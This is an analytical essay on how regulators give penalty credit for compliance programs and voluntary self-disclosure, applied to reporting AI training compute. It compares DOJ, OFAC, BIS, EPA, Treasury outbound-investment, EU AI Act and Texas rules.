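The main danger in giving credit is that companies will adopt compliance programs to earn it without actually complying. Kimberly Krawiec, another legal scholar, argued in *Cosmetic Compliance and the Failure of Negotiated Governance* (2003) that little evidence showed internal compliance structures reduced misconduct. Courts and regulators rewarded them anyway, partly because codes and training sessions are easy to see. Krawiec expected this to lead to too little deterrence and a lot of spending on programs that don't work. Enron, the energy company that collapsed in an accounting scandal in 2001, had a 64-page code of ethics, but its board set aside the code's conflict-of-interest rules so that the chief financial officer could run partnerships that did business with the company.

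A violation is some evidence against a compliance program, and it is strong evidence if the program was supposed to catch exactly that kind of mistake. But a violation doesn't by itself prove that the program failed, and DOJ accepts this in its general guidance. A program that stops nineteen violations out of twenty is a good one, but the agency will only open a file on the twentieth. Until July 2019, DOJ's Antitrust Division refused to consider compliance programs when deciding whether to charge a company, roughly on the view that a good program would have prevented the violation, which goes too far.

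An enforcer that gives credit for compliance programs has to tell a good program that failed once from a bad one, usually years later and often from documents the company chose. DOJ hired a compliance specialist, Hui Chen, in 2015 to help its prosecutors do this, but she left in 2017. OFAC won't try to judge whether a company disclosed in good faith, but it does judge whether compliance programs are adequate, which doesn't seem much easier.

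Credit for promised repairs raises a similar problem, because the agency grants it before knowing whether the company will keep its promises. DOJ has assigned its Corporate Enforcement Section to oversee companies' compliance with criminal settlements, according to *Whistleblower program coming to DOJ's fraud division, McDonald says in memo* (Appel, 2026).

### What the sentencing data show

Only the US Sentencing Guidelines, which federal judges use when they fine a convicted company, set a published amount of credit for a good compliance program. The judge starts from a base fine and works out a culpability score, which begins at 5 points. An effective compliance program subtracts 3 points. Going from 5 points to 2 lowers the minimum recommended fine from 100 percent of the base fine to 40 percent, so on a base fine of $10 million, the minimum would fall from $10 million to $4 million.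 A company loses the reduction if it unreasonably delayed reporting the offense after learning of it, and usually loses it if senior managers took part in the offense.

Almost no company sentenced in US federal court has received a lower penalty for having an effective compliance program. The US Sentencing Commission reviewed the first thirty years of its guidelines for organizations in *The Organizational Sentencing Guidelines* (2022). Of the 4,946 organizations that federal courts sentenced between fiscal years 1992 and 2021, 11 got the reduction, and nearly 90 percent had no program at all.

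These figures leave out most of the companies that a good program would have helped. Such companies presumably commit fewer crimes. When one of their employees does break the law, prosecutors may decline to charge the company or settle through a non-prosecution agreement, so no judge sentences it. About 70 percent of the organizations that courts sentenced had fewer than 50 employees, and businesses that small rarely have compliance staff. DOJ doesn't publish a count of the companies that avoided charges because of their programs. Its declination letters tend to cite disclosure, cooperation and remediation together, which makes it hard to tell how much the program mattered.

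So we can't tell from the figure of 11 how often a good program helps a company. It does suggest that a company should not count on a reduction at sentencing, and that most of the benefit, if any, comes earlier, at officials' discretion. A developer deciding whether to build a compute meter would find that benefit hard to value.

### A program for compute reporting

Compute reporting has an advantage over most areas of compliance because the program produces a number that an outsider can recalculate. An agency can check whether a company's compute log adds up more easily than it can test whether anti-bribery training changed anyone's behavior.

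The log should assign every chip-hour to a project, including idle time and time spent answering users' questions. Suppose a developer has 100,000 H100 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, but its logged projects account for only 140 million. At 40 percent of the chips' rated 16-bit speed, the missing 76 million chip-hours would be enough for a training run of about 1.1 × 10^26 operations. If the log covered only training projects, nobody would see the gap. A dishonest manager could still label a hidden training run as serving customers, but serving customers produces bills and network traffic that an auditor can compare with the log.

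Alerts have to come early enough for someone to act on them, and an alert at 80 percent of a 10^26 threshold may be too late. On a cluster rated at 10^20 operations per second and running at 40 percent of that speed, the remaining 20 percent would take just under six days. On a cluster ten times as large it would take about 14 hours, so a run could cross the threshold before anyone acted on a Friday evening alert. A better program would also send an alert whenever someone approves or extends a run whose projected total comes near the threshold, and it would record what managers did about each alert. Those records would be useful evidence after a violation because they would show the near misses that the company caught.

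The company also needs written rules for adding up the compute from separate runs, and it should adopt them before training starts. Each saved version of a model should carry forward the compute of the version it came from. A model with 9 × 10^25 operations of pretraining and 2 × 10^25 of fine-tuning would then show a total of 1.1 × 10^26, whichever team did the fine-tuning. If the law is unclear about whether to combine them, the total will alert the company's lawyers to the question, and the company can ask the agency. An agency should be suspicious of a company that changed its counting rule after seeing the total.

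A named officer should sign every report and, each quarter, a statement that the company has no unreported runs. The officer needs direct access to the board and the authority to pause a run, because otherwise the job is mainly to take the blame. If the law required companies to file these quarterly statements, a company that hid a run would have to lie in writing instead of just not reporting it.

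Finally, an outside auditor should compare the log with the company's cloud bills and the software records of which jobs ran on which machines. The auditor should look especially for large projects that stop just below the threshold and for new projects that start from their saved models. A company that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run can afford the audit.

An agency could base the credit on this evidence instead of on a general impression of the company's culture. A developer would qualify if its log balanced, its staff had answered earlier alerts, and its auditor had access to every site. Companies would still find ways to game such a test, but they would have to falsify records, which is riskier than writing a good code of conduct.

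### Could the White House accord supply the audits?

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have already promised some parts of a compliance program, though for a different purpose, by signing the White House accord of September 29, 2026. Each company is to have internal controls, an internal team that checks them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety*. The companies agreed in December to form the teams and hire the auditors by December 31, and to set minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027. The commitments remain voluntary and set no date by which the auditors must finish their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

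The accord's controls concern what models can do and whether they behave as intended, particularly in cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. They don't include compute totals, so an auditor could find that a company's safety monitoring works perfectly without checking whether the company had reported its training runs.

Even so, the audits could produce a useful list of the company's large training runs. The accord covers monitoring during training, and an auditor would need such a list to check that the monitoring is complete, because a team can't monitor a run it doesn't know about. An agency that could compare the list with the company's compute reports would quickly find any run missing from the reports. But the accord sends the auditors' findings to the board committee, and the agency would currently have no right under it to see the list.

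The quality of the audits is also uncertain. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that the accord does not specify who is qualified to do an assessment, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai runs a company that sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules, but the criticism is fair. Under the accord as written, a company could hire the firm that designed its controls, agree on a narrow scope and receive a favorable report. An agency that gave penalty credit for "an independent audit" without defining one would reward the sort of program that worried Krawiec.

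Anthropic's arrangements are more demanding than that. A team from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, now has much the same access as the company's own staff, and METR will publish what it finds about the risks. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate. The company says some information, such as compute and training details, can be too commercially sensitive to publish, and that it shares such material with evaluators instead. An evaluator with that access might be able to check a compute log, though the public would not see the figures.

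A government agency could ask the evaluator for a short signed statement that it had compared the log with the bills and machine records and found no unreported run above the threshold. The evaluator wouldn't need to publish its findings, but it would have to keep its working papers in case the agency later had reason to doubt the statement. Congress or the agency would need to write this into the compute rule, since the accord doesn't require it. The rule would also have to cover companies outside the accord, including Amazon and Microsoft, which rent out much of the computing power that other developers use.

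Requiring companies to give the government their auditors' findings would bring back Arlen's problem, because a company that expects the government to see its audit has a reason to keep the audit narrow. The agency could respond by setting the minimum scope itself and giving the penalty credit only to companies whose auditors check every cluster, owned or rented.

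## Can disclosure be voluntary when reporting is already required?

A company that discloses an illegal chip shipment had no duty to report it, so BIS lowers the penalty in exchange for information it was not owed. A developer that missed a compute report still has to file that report to end its violation. If the agency then halves the penalty, it seems to be rewarding the developer for filing, seven months late, a report the law already required.

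The duty to report usually continues after the deadline. A developer whose run passed the threshold in May must still file the report in December, when an engineer adds up the logs. It can't refuse because a late report would incriminate it, since American corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination.

Besides the overdue report, a voluntary self-disclosure has to explain why the company missed the deadline and whether it missed other reports. Reporting laws don't normally require that explanation, and the agency needs it to tell whether the company miscounted its compute or concealed it. An agency could give credit for the explanation even if it gave none for the report.

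The timing of a report is also voluntary in practice, though not in law. If nobody outside the company knows about a training run, and reporting it late costs as much as never reporting it, a company that cares only about money won't report it.

### The Justice Department's exclusion

Under the Department of Justice's 2026 policy, a disclosure isn't voluntary if the company was already obligated to make it. According to Davis Polk, only an obligation to disclose to the department itself counts, so a developer that missed a compute report owed to another agency could still make a voluntary disclosure. The Criminal Division's May 2025 policy had the same limit.

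A developer would owe its compute report to BIS or some other regulator. Under a literal reading of the condition, a developer that hid a training run from BIS could still earn a declination, because it never had a duty to tell prosecutors. The condition would mainly exclude companies that had promised DOJ in an earlier settlement to report any further crimes.

An older policy for US Attorneys' offices had a broader exclusion, which covered disclosures that a company had to make under a regulation, a contract or a prior DOJ resolution, according to Jenner & Block's *DOJ Expands the Reach of Its Policies on Self-Disclosure of Corporate Misconduct*. A compute reporting rule is a regulation, so a disclosure that it required would probably not have qualified. The 2026 policy replaced the separate policies of DOJ's divisions and the US Attorneys' offices, as Debevoise's *DOJ Announces Department-Wide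 Corporate Enforcement Policy* (2026) explains.

A developer that suspects a manager hid the run should still write to both DOJ and BIS, although Debevoise notes that a good-faith disclosure to a regulator alone may qualify in some circumstances. The developer should learn fairly soon whether its disclosure counts, because the policy instructs prosecutors to tell companies as soon as practicable.

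If prosecutors read the exclusion more broadly, the developer would lose its declination but could still get the non-prosecution agreement and reduced fine available for a "near miss." According to Paul, Weiss' *DOJ Releases First-Ever Department-Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy*, DOJ withholds those benefits too when aggravating circumstances are particularly egregious or multiple.

The continuing duty to file could also interfere with a criminal investigation. Prosecutors sometimes ask a company to postpone interviews or other steps that might disrupt their own work. A developer might worry that filing the overdue report would violate such a request by alerting the people named in it. The policy allows a company to do what the law requires as long as it warns DOJ early enough for prosecutors to respond.

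### When a cloud provider must report the same run

OFAC's definition of a voluntary self-disclosure doesn't exclude violations that the company itself had a duty to report. The disclosure must be "self-initiated", which rules out one that a government official suggested or ordered. OFAC explained that it had in mind a regulator telling a particular company to come forward, so a standing duty to file probably wouldn't count as a suggestion. OFAC also accepts that a bank can earn credit for disclosing a transaction after filing a suspicious activity report on it, as banking law requires, provided OFAC hasn't already learned of the violation.

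The OFAC exclusion that would matter for compute denies credit for self-disclosure when a third party has to report the same violation and does so. OFAC wants to give credit only for information it wouldn't otherwise get. Under the current text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, the exclusion applies only when the third party has blocked or rejected a transaction. As written, it wouldn't cover a cloud provider that reports a training run, because the provider hasn't blocked anything. But an agency designing a compute regime might well adopt a similar one.

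Suppose a law requires cloud providers to report every customer that trains a model above the threshold. (The 2024 cloud proposal covered only foreign customers.) A developer trains such a model on a rented cluster and fails to file its own report. The table compares OFAC's rule with the timing rule BIS uses for ordinary export violations, assuming the developer meets every other condition.

| What happens | OFAC's third-party rule | BIS's timing rule |
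|---|---|---|
| Developer discloses January 10; provider reports February 1 | No credit | Credit |
| Provider reports January 10; developer discloses February 1 | No credit | Credit, unless an agency has already begun an inquiry |
| Developer discloses January 10; provider never reports | Credit | Credit |

Under OFAC's rule, the developer in the first row loses its credit even though it came forward three weeks before the provider and may not have known that the provider would report. The provider's report removes the credit if it arrives at any time before OFAC closes the case.

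The loss is only partial, because the developer could still get OFAC's reduction for substantial cooperation. OFAC designed that reduction to give companies reported by someone else much of the benefit of disclosing.

OFAC's reasoning works well for banks. A bank's report of a blocked payment identifies the payment and the sanctions problem, and OFAC can subpoena the rest. A cloud provider would know much less about a violation. It could report that a customer used 50,000 chips for ten weeks, but it might not know whether the chips were training one model or answering users' questions. If the developer did half the training on its own cluster, the provider's half could fall below the threshold, leaving the provider with nothing to report. Even if the provider did file a report, someone at the agency would have to notice that the developer hadn't. The developer's disclosure could easily be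 what revealed the violation, and by OFAC's own reasoning it would then deserve credit.

The exclusion also covers violations "substantially similar" to the one the third party reported, which OFAC defines as part of the same series or pattern of conduct. If the developer missed reports for one run on the rented cluster and three on its own machines, the provider's report of the first run could disqualify the developer from credit for all four, including three that no outsider could have reported. A compute agency that copied this wording would discourage companies from disclosing the violations it was least likely to find.

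There is a good argument for OFAC's rule, though. Under a pure timing rule, a provider could tell the developer on Wednesday that its report will go out on Friday, and the developer could disclose on Thursday. The agency would then give up half the penalty to learn about the run one day earlier. OFAC's rule prevents this without requiring officials to investigate what the developer knew on Thursday.

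OFAC wrote its rule for thousands of banks and exporters. BIS expected no more than 15 companies to exceed its compute thresholds, and an agency with so few cases could compare each disclosure with the provider's report. It could give credit only for the runs and facts that the report would not have revealed. The developer with four missed runs would keep its credit for the three on its own machines.

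### Penalties that grow with the delay

Some agencies avoid the question of whether a late report is voluntary by setting the penalty according to how late it is. OFAC's guidelines have a schedule for late reports that is separate from the base-penalty table for prohibited transactions. The current eCFR text allows a penalty of up to $3,550 for a required report filed within 30 days of the deadline, and up to $7,104 for one filed later. If the report concerns blocked assets, OFAC can add $1,422 for every 30 days of delay, for up to ten years. The maximum penalty for a report seven months late would be $7,104, or about $17,000 if it concerned blocked assets.

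OFAC's *Inflation Adjustment of Civil Monetary Penalties* (2025) had raised the first two figures slightly, to $3,642 and $7,289. The older figures probably came back by accident, because they appeared in a September 2024 notice of a record-keeping rule (Export Compliance Daily, 2024) that took effect after the inflation adjustment. There was no adjustment in 2026 because the government shutdown left OMB, the White House budget office, without the price data it needed, according to OMB's *Cancellation of Penalty Inflation Adjustments for 2026*.

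A company that discovers it forgot an OFAC report faces only a small penalty for filing late, so it hardly needs a discount to come forward. But it also has little reason to file on time. OFAC can tolerate this because the report usually accompanies a more serious duty, such as freezing the assets, that carries much larger penalties. In a compute regime, the report may be the only duty. A developer that could keep a training run from the government for seven months for a $7,104 penalty might reasonably treat it as a business expense.

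OFAC imposes far larger penalties when a company's conduct was legal only if it filed a report. Some general licenses, which allow a class of otherwise prohibited transactions, require the company to file reports. A company that files late can lose the license's protection, which makes the transactions apparent violations. OFAC can then apply the larger penalties for prohibited transactions. The November 2026 chip rule carries a similar risk for exporters.

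The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) makes finer distinctions between late reports. In covered industries, a factory that uses more than 10,000 pounds of a listed toxic chemical in a year generally has to report to the agency by the following July 1. Like a developer counting operations, the factory has to add up its use from many places and compare the total with a threshold. Under a 1992 enforcement policy, the EPA's penalty for a late report starts low and rises each day until, after a year, it equals the penalty for not reporting at all.

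A daily increase in the penalty gives a company a reason to file today instead of next week, whether or not the filing counts as voluntary, but only if the increases are large enough to matter. The statute treats each day of delay as a separate violation, with a maximum of $71,545 a day after the January 2025 adjustment. The EPA could in theory demand over $15 million for a report seven months late, though its policy produces much smaller sums.

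### Credit for a missed report

In its antiboycott program, BIS already gives companies credit for disclosing their own failures to report. An American company must report most requests, even those it refuses, to support a foreign boycott that the US government opposes, mainly the Arab League's boycott of Israel. Such a request might be a line in a purchase order asking the seller to certify that the goods contain no Israeli parts. For requests received in the United States, reports are due to BIS by the end of the month after the quarter of receipt.

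BIS accepts voluntary disclosures of missed boycott reports, even though companies are already required to file those reports. The boycott program closely resembles the compute reporting that BIS proposed in 2024. BIS would have collected the compute reports quarterly, and in both programs a company can break the rule simply by failing to report.

The resulting penalties have been small. In 2023, Regal Beloit FZE, the Dubai affiliate of an American manufacturer, paid $283,500 to settle 84 failures to report boycott requests. Pratt & Whitney Component Solutions, which makes aircraft engine parts, paid $48,750 for 13 such failures. Both companies had disclosed the violations themselves. They paid $3,375 and $3,750 per missed report, about 1 percent of the statutory maximum. The settlements show that an existing duty to report doesn't have to rule out credit, but not how much the disclosures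 saved, since BIS might also have accepted a small penalty from a company it caught.

The antiboycott rules address one overlap between required and voluntary reporting. If a company files a required boycott report that reveals it complied with the boycott, BIS treats that report as information from another source, so the company can't present the same facts as a voluntary disclosure once BIS has begun an inquiry. A compute reporting regime might need a similar rule for reports that reveal an export violation, such as training by a restricted customer.

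The EPA goes further and can waive the entire punitive part of the penalty, which is based on the seriousness of the violation. It can still collect any money the company saved by breaking the rule. To get the full waiver, a company must meet nine conditions in the EPA's Audit Policy, last revised in 2000. Among other things, it must disclose the violation in writing within 21 days of discovering it, usually correct it within 60 days, prevent a recurrence, and cooperate with the agency. It also can't have had the same or a closely related violation at that facility in the past three years. Many companies have used the policy for missed toxic-chemical reports. Since 2015, an online system has resolved most of those disclosures automatically if the company certifies that it met all the conditions.

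The EPA considers whether a company discovered the violation voluntarily, not whether it already had a duty to report. A factory qualifies for credit if its own audit uncovers a missed chemical report that was due in July, but not if it finds excess pollution through monitoring that its permit requires. This distinction makes sense if the aim is to encourage audits beyond the legal minimum.

A compute law that denied credit for violations found through compulsory monitoring could cause trouble. If the law required developers to keep a compute log, a developer that found a missed report by reading the log might get no credit for disclosing it. The companies with the best records would then have the least reason to come forward. The law could avoid this by requiring the log but treating any search through it for missed reports as voluntary.

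The Audit Policy also addresses Arlen's worry that companies will avoid looking for violations. A company that finds a violation through a systematic audit or compliance program can have 100 percent of the seriousness-based penalty waived. One that finds it by luck and meets the other eight conditions can have 75 percent waived. The developer whose engineer noticed the missed run while doing something else would be in the 75 percent group.

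The Internal Revenue Service has a simpler arrangement for foreign bank accounts. An American whose foreign accounts hold more than $10,000 in total at any point in a year must file a report. Someone who missed one can file it late with an explanation. The IRS won't impose a penalty if the person had already reported the income from the accounts and paid the tax on it, and the IRS had not yet contacted them about the missing reports or begun an examination.

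The tax condition distinguishes people who forgot to file a form from people who hid an account, because someone who has declared the income has usually hidden nothing important. A compute agency could look for similar signs that a missing report concealed nothing else. It could check whether the developer ran the usual safety tests on the unreported model, listed the run in its internal records and showed the figures to its auditor. A developer that did all three probably wasn't hiding the run, though a careful one could do all three and still be hiding it.

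Foreign-account reports also led to a dispute over what counts as one violation, which a compute law should define in advance. Alexandru Bittner failed to file proper reports for five years, and the government sought $10,000 for every account he should have listed, or $2.72 million. In 2023, the Supreme Court held in *Bittner v. United States* that the penalty for a non-willful violation applies per report, not per account, which limited his total to $50,000. A quarterly compute notice might similarly list several training runs and clusters. Without a definition, a developer that missed a notice covering six runs could not tell whether a 50 percent discount would apply to one penalty or six.

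The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021, which required most small companies to tell the Treasury who owns them, contains a 90-day correction period. A company that files an inaccurate report escapes liability if it corrects the report voluntarily and promptly, and no later than 90 days after filing it. The period doesn't cover missing reports, which makes it a weaker precedent. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States from reporting, leaving only certain foreign companies registered to do business in an American state subject to the requirement. The Act's wording is still useful, but there is very little experience of how companies respond to it.

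### When the credit should run out

All these agencies treat an honest mistake differently from concealment, although they draw the line in different ways. For foreign accounts, the maximum penalty is $16,536 per report for a non-willful violation and, for a willful one, $165,353 or half the account balance, whichever is greater. The 90-day period for correcting ownership reports doesn't protect a company that knowingly filed a false report to evade the requirement. A compute regime could similarly impose a small penalty for a miscount and a much larger one for hiding a run. The agency would then need evidence of what managers knew, which is another reason to make the company's explanation a condition of any credit.

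A correction period can start at the reporting deadline or when the violation is discovered, and for compute the choice would matter a lot. Suppose the developer's report was due on July 15 and its engineer found the missed run on December 1. A 90-day period starting at the deadline would have ended in October, before anyone knew about the problem. Under the EPA's rule, the 21-day disclosure period would start on December 1, so the company would have until December 22 to disclose the violation and until January 30 to correct it.

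Starting the clock at discovery is fairer to the developer, but the agency then has to establish when discovery happened. The EPA counts from the day any officer, employee or agent had an objectively reasonable basis to believe that a violation had or might have occurred. Under that rule, the clock would start with the engineer's calculation rather than the board meeting six weeks later, and managers couldn't delay it by avoiding the information.

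Most of the programs also stop giving credit once the government has found a violation or is likely to. The IRS doesn't offer its waiver once it has contacted the taxpayer. The EPA requires a company to disclose before an inspection, an information request or a third party's complaint would probably have exposed the violation. OFAC's fixed penalties for late reports don't depend on who noticed first, but its separate penalties for ignoring a demand for information can be much larger. They reach $72,876 where OFAC believes the transactions exceed $500,000, and OFAC can impose the penalty again each month. Ignoring a demand for seven months could cost about $510,000, compared with $7,104 for filing a report seven months late.

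This cutoff creates a problem in an industry with only a few large developers. The agency could easily write to all of them each year and ask whether they had trained anything above the threshold. Under OFAC's definition, a company that responds to an official inquiry, or comes forward because an official suggested it, hasn't made a voluntary disclosure. A routine letter could therefore disqualify the whole industry from the credit, even for runs the agency knew nothing about.

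The agency could solve this by treating a general survey differently from an inquiry about a particular company or run. The survey could give developers 30 days to correct old mistakes and still receive some credit, which they would lose if they answered falsely or not at all. A developer that had honestly miscounted would then have a reason to check its logs before replying.

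## Which AI and compute rules already give credit for self-correction?

The US Treasury's outbound investment rule comes closest to combining a compute report with credit for self-disclosure. American investors must report certain deals with Chinese AI companies, depending partly on how much compute those companies used to train their models, and Treasury considers self-disclosure when it sets a penalty. The EU can fine developers for missing a compute notification, but its law doesn't list self-disclosure as a reason to reduce the fine. Texas excuses some companies that find their own violations, even if they never tell the state.

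### The outbound investment rule

U.S. Treasury's *Provisions Pertaining to U.S. Investments in Certain National Security Technologies and Products* (2024) took effect on January 2, 2025, and covers American investment in Chinese companies that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI. Investors have to notify Treasury if the Chinese company develops an AI system trained with more than 10^23 operations. The investment is illegal if the system was trained with more than 10^25 operations, or more than 10^24 if it was trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA.

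A system's intended use can also trigger the rule, regardless of its compute. Treasury bans investment in AI meant for military use or mass surveillance and requires notice of investment in AI meant to control robots. It received about 100 notifications across AI and semiconductors in the first 21 months, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Regulations* (2026).

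Investors have to report on someone else's compute, so they can easily get the figure wrong. Suppose a fund buys a stake in a Chinese startup in March, after the founders say that their largest model took 8 × 10^22 operations to train. In September, an engineer at the startup mentions that the real figure was 3 × 10^23. The fund then has 30 days to notify Treasury. If it asked sensible questions in March and had no reason to doubt the answers, it hasn't broken the rule and doesn't need a reduced penalty.

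A reporting law for developers could likewise start the filing period when a company learns that a run crossed the threshold, as long as the law also required companies to make a reasonable effort to count their compute.

Under U.S. Treasury's *Penalties*, investors that break the rule can be fined up to $377,700 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater, the same maximum as for most sanctions violations. Treasury "will consider" a voluntary self-disclosure and how promptly the investor made it, but it hasn't committed to any percentage reduction.

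The U.S. Treasury's *Outbound Investment Security Program Enforcement Overview and Guidance* (2025) lists the other facts officials may weigh, including the harm to national security, whether the investor acted on purpose, the seniority of those who knew, and how long the investor waited after learning of the problem. Spending on compliance staff, outside lawyers and auditors can also count in an investor's favor, again with no set amount of credit.

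Treasury's list of disclosures that don't qualify for credit resembles OFAC's, but it is more lenient toward an investor that reports first, because a third party's report removes the credit only if it arrives before the investor's. An earlier third-party report to Treasury or any other US agency removes the credit even if the investor didn't know about it. Treasury also has no equivalent to the 120 days that the Justice Department allows a company after an employee complains internally.

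For missed reports, the most important exclusion covers a filing "made pursuant to a required notification". A fund that forgot a notice and files it four months late is still filing a required notice, so filing it probably earns no credit by itself. But Treasury's guidance counts late and missing notices as violations and strongly encourages anyone who may have committed a violation to disclose it. Investors have two main duties, to report some deals and to stay out of others, and that encouragement would be empty for the first duty if nobody could earn credit for disclosing a missed report.

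The better reading is that the fund can earn credit by sending a separate letter explaining why it missed the deadline and who was involved. A compute law should state explicitly that such a letter earns credit, because a company's lawyers will hesitate to recommend disclosure if they have to infer the credit from the structure of the guidance.

Treasury is stricter about corrections. An investor that finds a material error in a notice it has filed must correct it within 30 days, and the guidance lists this as an example of a disclosure that generally doesn't qualify for self-disclosure credit. The original error may itself have been a violation, so the investor may have to report its own violation without getting that credit. It can still benefit from cooperating and acting quickly, and Treasury doesn't penalize every violation.

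The regulation leaves some doubt about how firm these exclusions are. It provides that such filings "may not be assessed" as voluntary, which could mean that Treasury can't give the credit or only that it might not. The word "generally" in the guidance suggests the second meaning.

### The first penalty for a missing notice

Treasury's first penalty under the rule was for a failure to report. In April 2025, a Chinese fund invested about $92,478 in Noematrix, a Shanghai company that develops AI for robots. The fund was controlled by Amidi, LLC, the American parent of the startup investor Plug and Play Tech Center. Amidi had to notify Treasury of the deal but didn't. Treasury found the investment through its own monitoring and fined Amidi $200,000, according to *Treasury Issues First Penalty Under Outbound Investment Security Program, Fining Amidi $200,000* (2026). It imposed the fine in July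 2026 and announced it on October 7, according to Simpson Thacher's *Treasury Announces First Enforcement Penalty*.

That penalty for one missing form was more than twice what the fund invested and about 53 percent of the $377,700 maximum. By contrast, the two companies that disclosed their missed boycott reports to BIS paid less than $4,000 per report.

If Treasury had applied OFAC's formula for careless sanctions violations, the base penalty would have been $100,000 without a disclosure and about $46,000 with one. Treasury's investment office isn't bound by that formula, and it fined Amidi twice the higher figure. We don't know how much less Amidi would have paid if it had come forward first. But the case shows that an agency can impose a substantial fine for a missing report even when the deal was small.

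The penalty may not have depended on compute, since the rule's robotics category would cover a company like Noematrix however it trained its models. That probably made the case easier, because Treasury could learn from public information that Noematrix works on robots, but would have needed the company's records or a good estimate to show that a model took more than 10^23 operations to train.

### What Congress changed

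In December 2025, Congress put the program into statute with the Comprehensive Outbound Investment National Security (COINS) Act. Skadden's *US Treasury’s ‘Reverse CFIUS’ Authority Is Codified and Some Restrictions Are Clarified* (2026) found that the act largely keeps the existing penalties. The act also directs Treasury to create new disclosure mechanisms and a process for deals that nobody reported, according to Dechert's *2026 FDI and National Security Review*. If that process works, an investor that doesn't disclose a missed notice will be more likely to be caught.

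The compute thresholds may not last long. On October 22, 2026, Treasury proposed regulations that would ban investment in covered Chinese companies that develop any AI system, as WilmerHale's *Treasury Proposes Major Expansion of Outbound Investment Rules* (2026) explains. The ban would replace the current tiers, which are based on use and training compute. An investor disclosing an AI deal would then usually be admitting to a banned investment rather than a failure to file a form. For a banned investment, Treasury can both fine the investor and force it to sell its stake.

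Treasury must issue final regulations by March 13, 2027, and the existing rule applies until it does, according to the law firm Wiley's *Treasury’s Proposed Outbound Investment Rule Adds Biotech and AI Prohibitions*. Under the proposal, the existing rule would also continue to govern conduct that occurred while it was in force. Its self-disclosure provision would therefore still apply to a fund that discovers in 2028 that it failed to file a required notice in 2025.

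### Missed reports on chip exports

The Bureau of Industry and Security's general disclosure procedure should cover a missed report under the November 2026 chip rule, because the bureau issued that rule as an amendment to the Export Administration Regulations. Companies can use the procedure for violations of those regulations other than boycott violations, which have a separate procedure.

The size of the credit depends on whether BIS treats the missing report as a paperwork error or as an unlicensed export. Suppose an exporter sends $40 million of chips to an American company's data center in Malaysia and forgets to file the report that exempts the shipment from licensing. If BIS considers this a minor violation, the exporter can use the fast-track procedure and will probably get a warning letter. If BIS considers it a careless unlicensed export, the base penalty is up to $40 million, or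 up to $20 million if the exporter discloses the violation.

BIS would have some reason to be lenient, because it lowers penalties when it would probably have granted a license, and it wrote the exemption for buyers like this one. But it would also have reason to take the violation seriously, because it needs the reports to check that exempt chips stay with the companies that bought them. An exporter has a good case for the fast track if it filed one report late, but not if it has filed none for a year.

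The chip rule also gives some data centers time to comply. Those that already supply significant compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country have 90 days from November 19, or until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. Those that continue without one "face future export restrictions". An operator that applies will have to tell BIS about services it has been providing, perhaps for years.

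Operators might have assumed that those earlier services were legal, but Morrison Foerster warns that, in the rule, BIS makes "significant but contestable assertions" about past deployments of this kind. A license application probably wouldn't count as a voluntary self-disclosure, because the applicant requests permission without admitting a violation. An operator with doubts about its past conduct should consider filing both, with the disclosure first.

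### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act has two lists of factors for setting fines, and only one includes self-disclosure. Article 99 covers fines that national authorities impose, for example on companies that sell AI systems for hiring or medical use. Those authorities should consider how they learned of the infringement, particularly whether the company reported it. They should also consider how far the company cooperated, whether it acted intentionally, and what it did to limit the harm.

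A developer that fails to notify the European Commission of a training run above 10^25 operations falls under Article 101 instead. If the failure was intentional or negligent, the Commission can fine the developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission has had this power since August 2026.

Under Article 101, the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the infringement and keep the fine proportionate, but the article doesn't list self-disclosure as a factor. A developer that admits a missed notification after two months can argue that the infringement was shorter than if it had waited two years, and that its candor makes the infringement less grave. But the article doesn't require the Commission to fine it less than a developer caught after the same two months. This is odd, because the Commission depends heavily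 on developers to tell it about their training runs.

The Commission must take account of commitments a developer made in a code of practice. The code for general-purpose models, published in July 2025, covers documentation, copyright, and safety and security. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and several other large developers signed it, while Meta refused. The Commission has said it may treat these commitments as a mitigating factor, but it hasn't said how much they would reduce a fine.

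This is closer to compliance-program credit than to self-disclosure credit, and it doesn't fit a missed compute notification very well, because a developer can run excellent safety tests and still miscount its training operations. The code's documentation form asks for a model's training compute, so a developer that filled it in honestly would at least have a record showing it didn't hide the total. Signing the code shouldn't earn much credit on its own, since a developer that signs and then ignores its commitments is no better than one that never signed.

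### Texas and Colorado

Texas lets companies avoid a penalty altogether by correcting a violation after they are notified of it. Its Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, bans certain uses of AI, such as building a system intended to encourage self-harm, but doesn't require compute reports. The state's attorney general must notify a company and wait 60 days before suing. The company avoids the suit if, within that time, it fixes the violation, changes its internal policies to prevent another, and sends the attorney general a written statement with evidence of the fix.

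The penalty is $10,000 to $12,000 for a curable violation that the company doesn't fix, and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that can't be cured.

A cure period of this kind would work badly for compute reporting. Suppose a developer deliberately leaves a training run out of its July report, and the government finds out two years later. The developer could report the run within 60 days of the government's letter, promise to do better and pay nothing. It would have no financial reason to report on time, or to come forward before the letter. Late reporting also doesn't repair the main harm, because the government can't oversee a training run that ended two years ago.

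The Texas law also protects a company that discovers a violation through testing, including attempts to make its own system misbehave, or through feedback from users and other companies. Discovery through an internal review also qualifies if the company substantially follows a recognized risk-management framework, such as that of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The company doesn't have to tell the attorney general what it found. Read literally, the provision doesn't require the company to fix the problem either, though a court might be reluctant to excuse one that found a violation and let it continue.

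This defense answers Arlen's worry, because a company that looks for violations is safer than one that doesn't. But the state gives up a lot in return. The defense makes no sense for a rule whose whole purpose is to inform the government, because it lets a company keep its discovery to itself.

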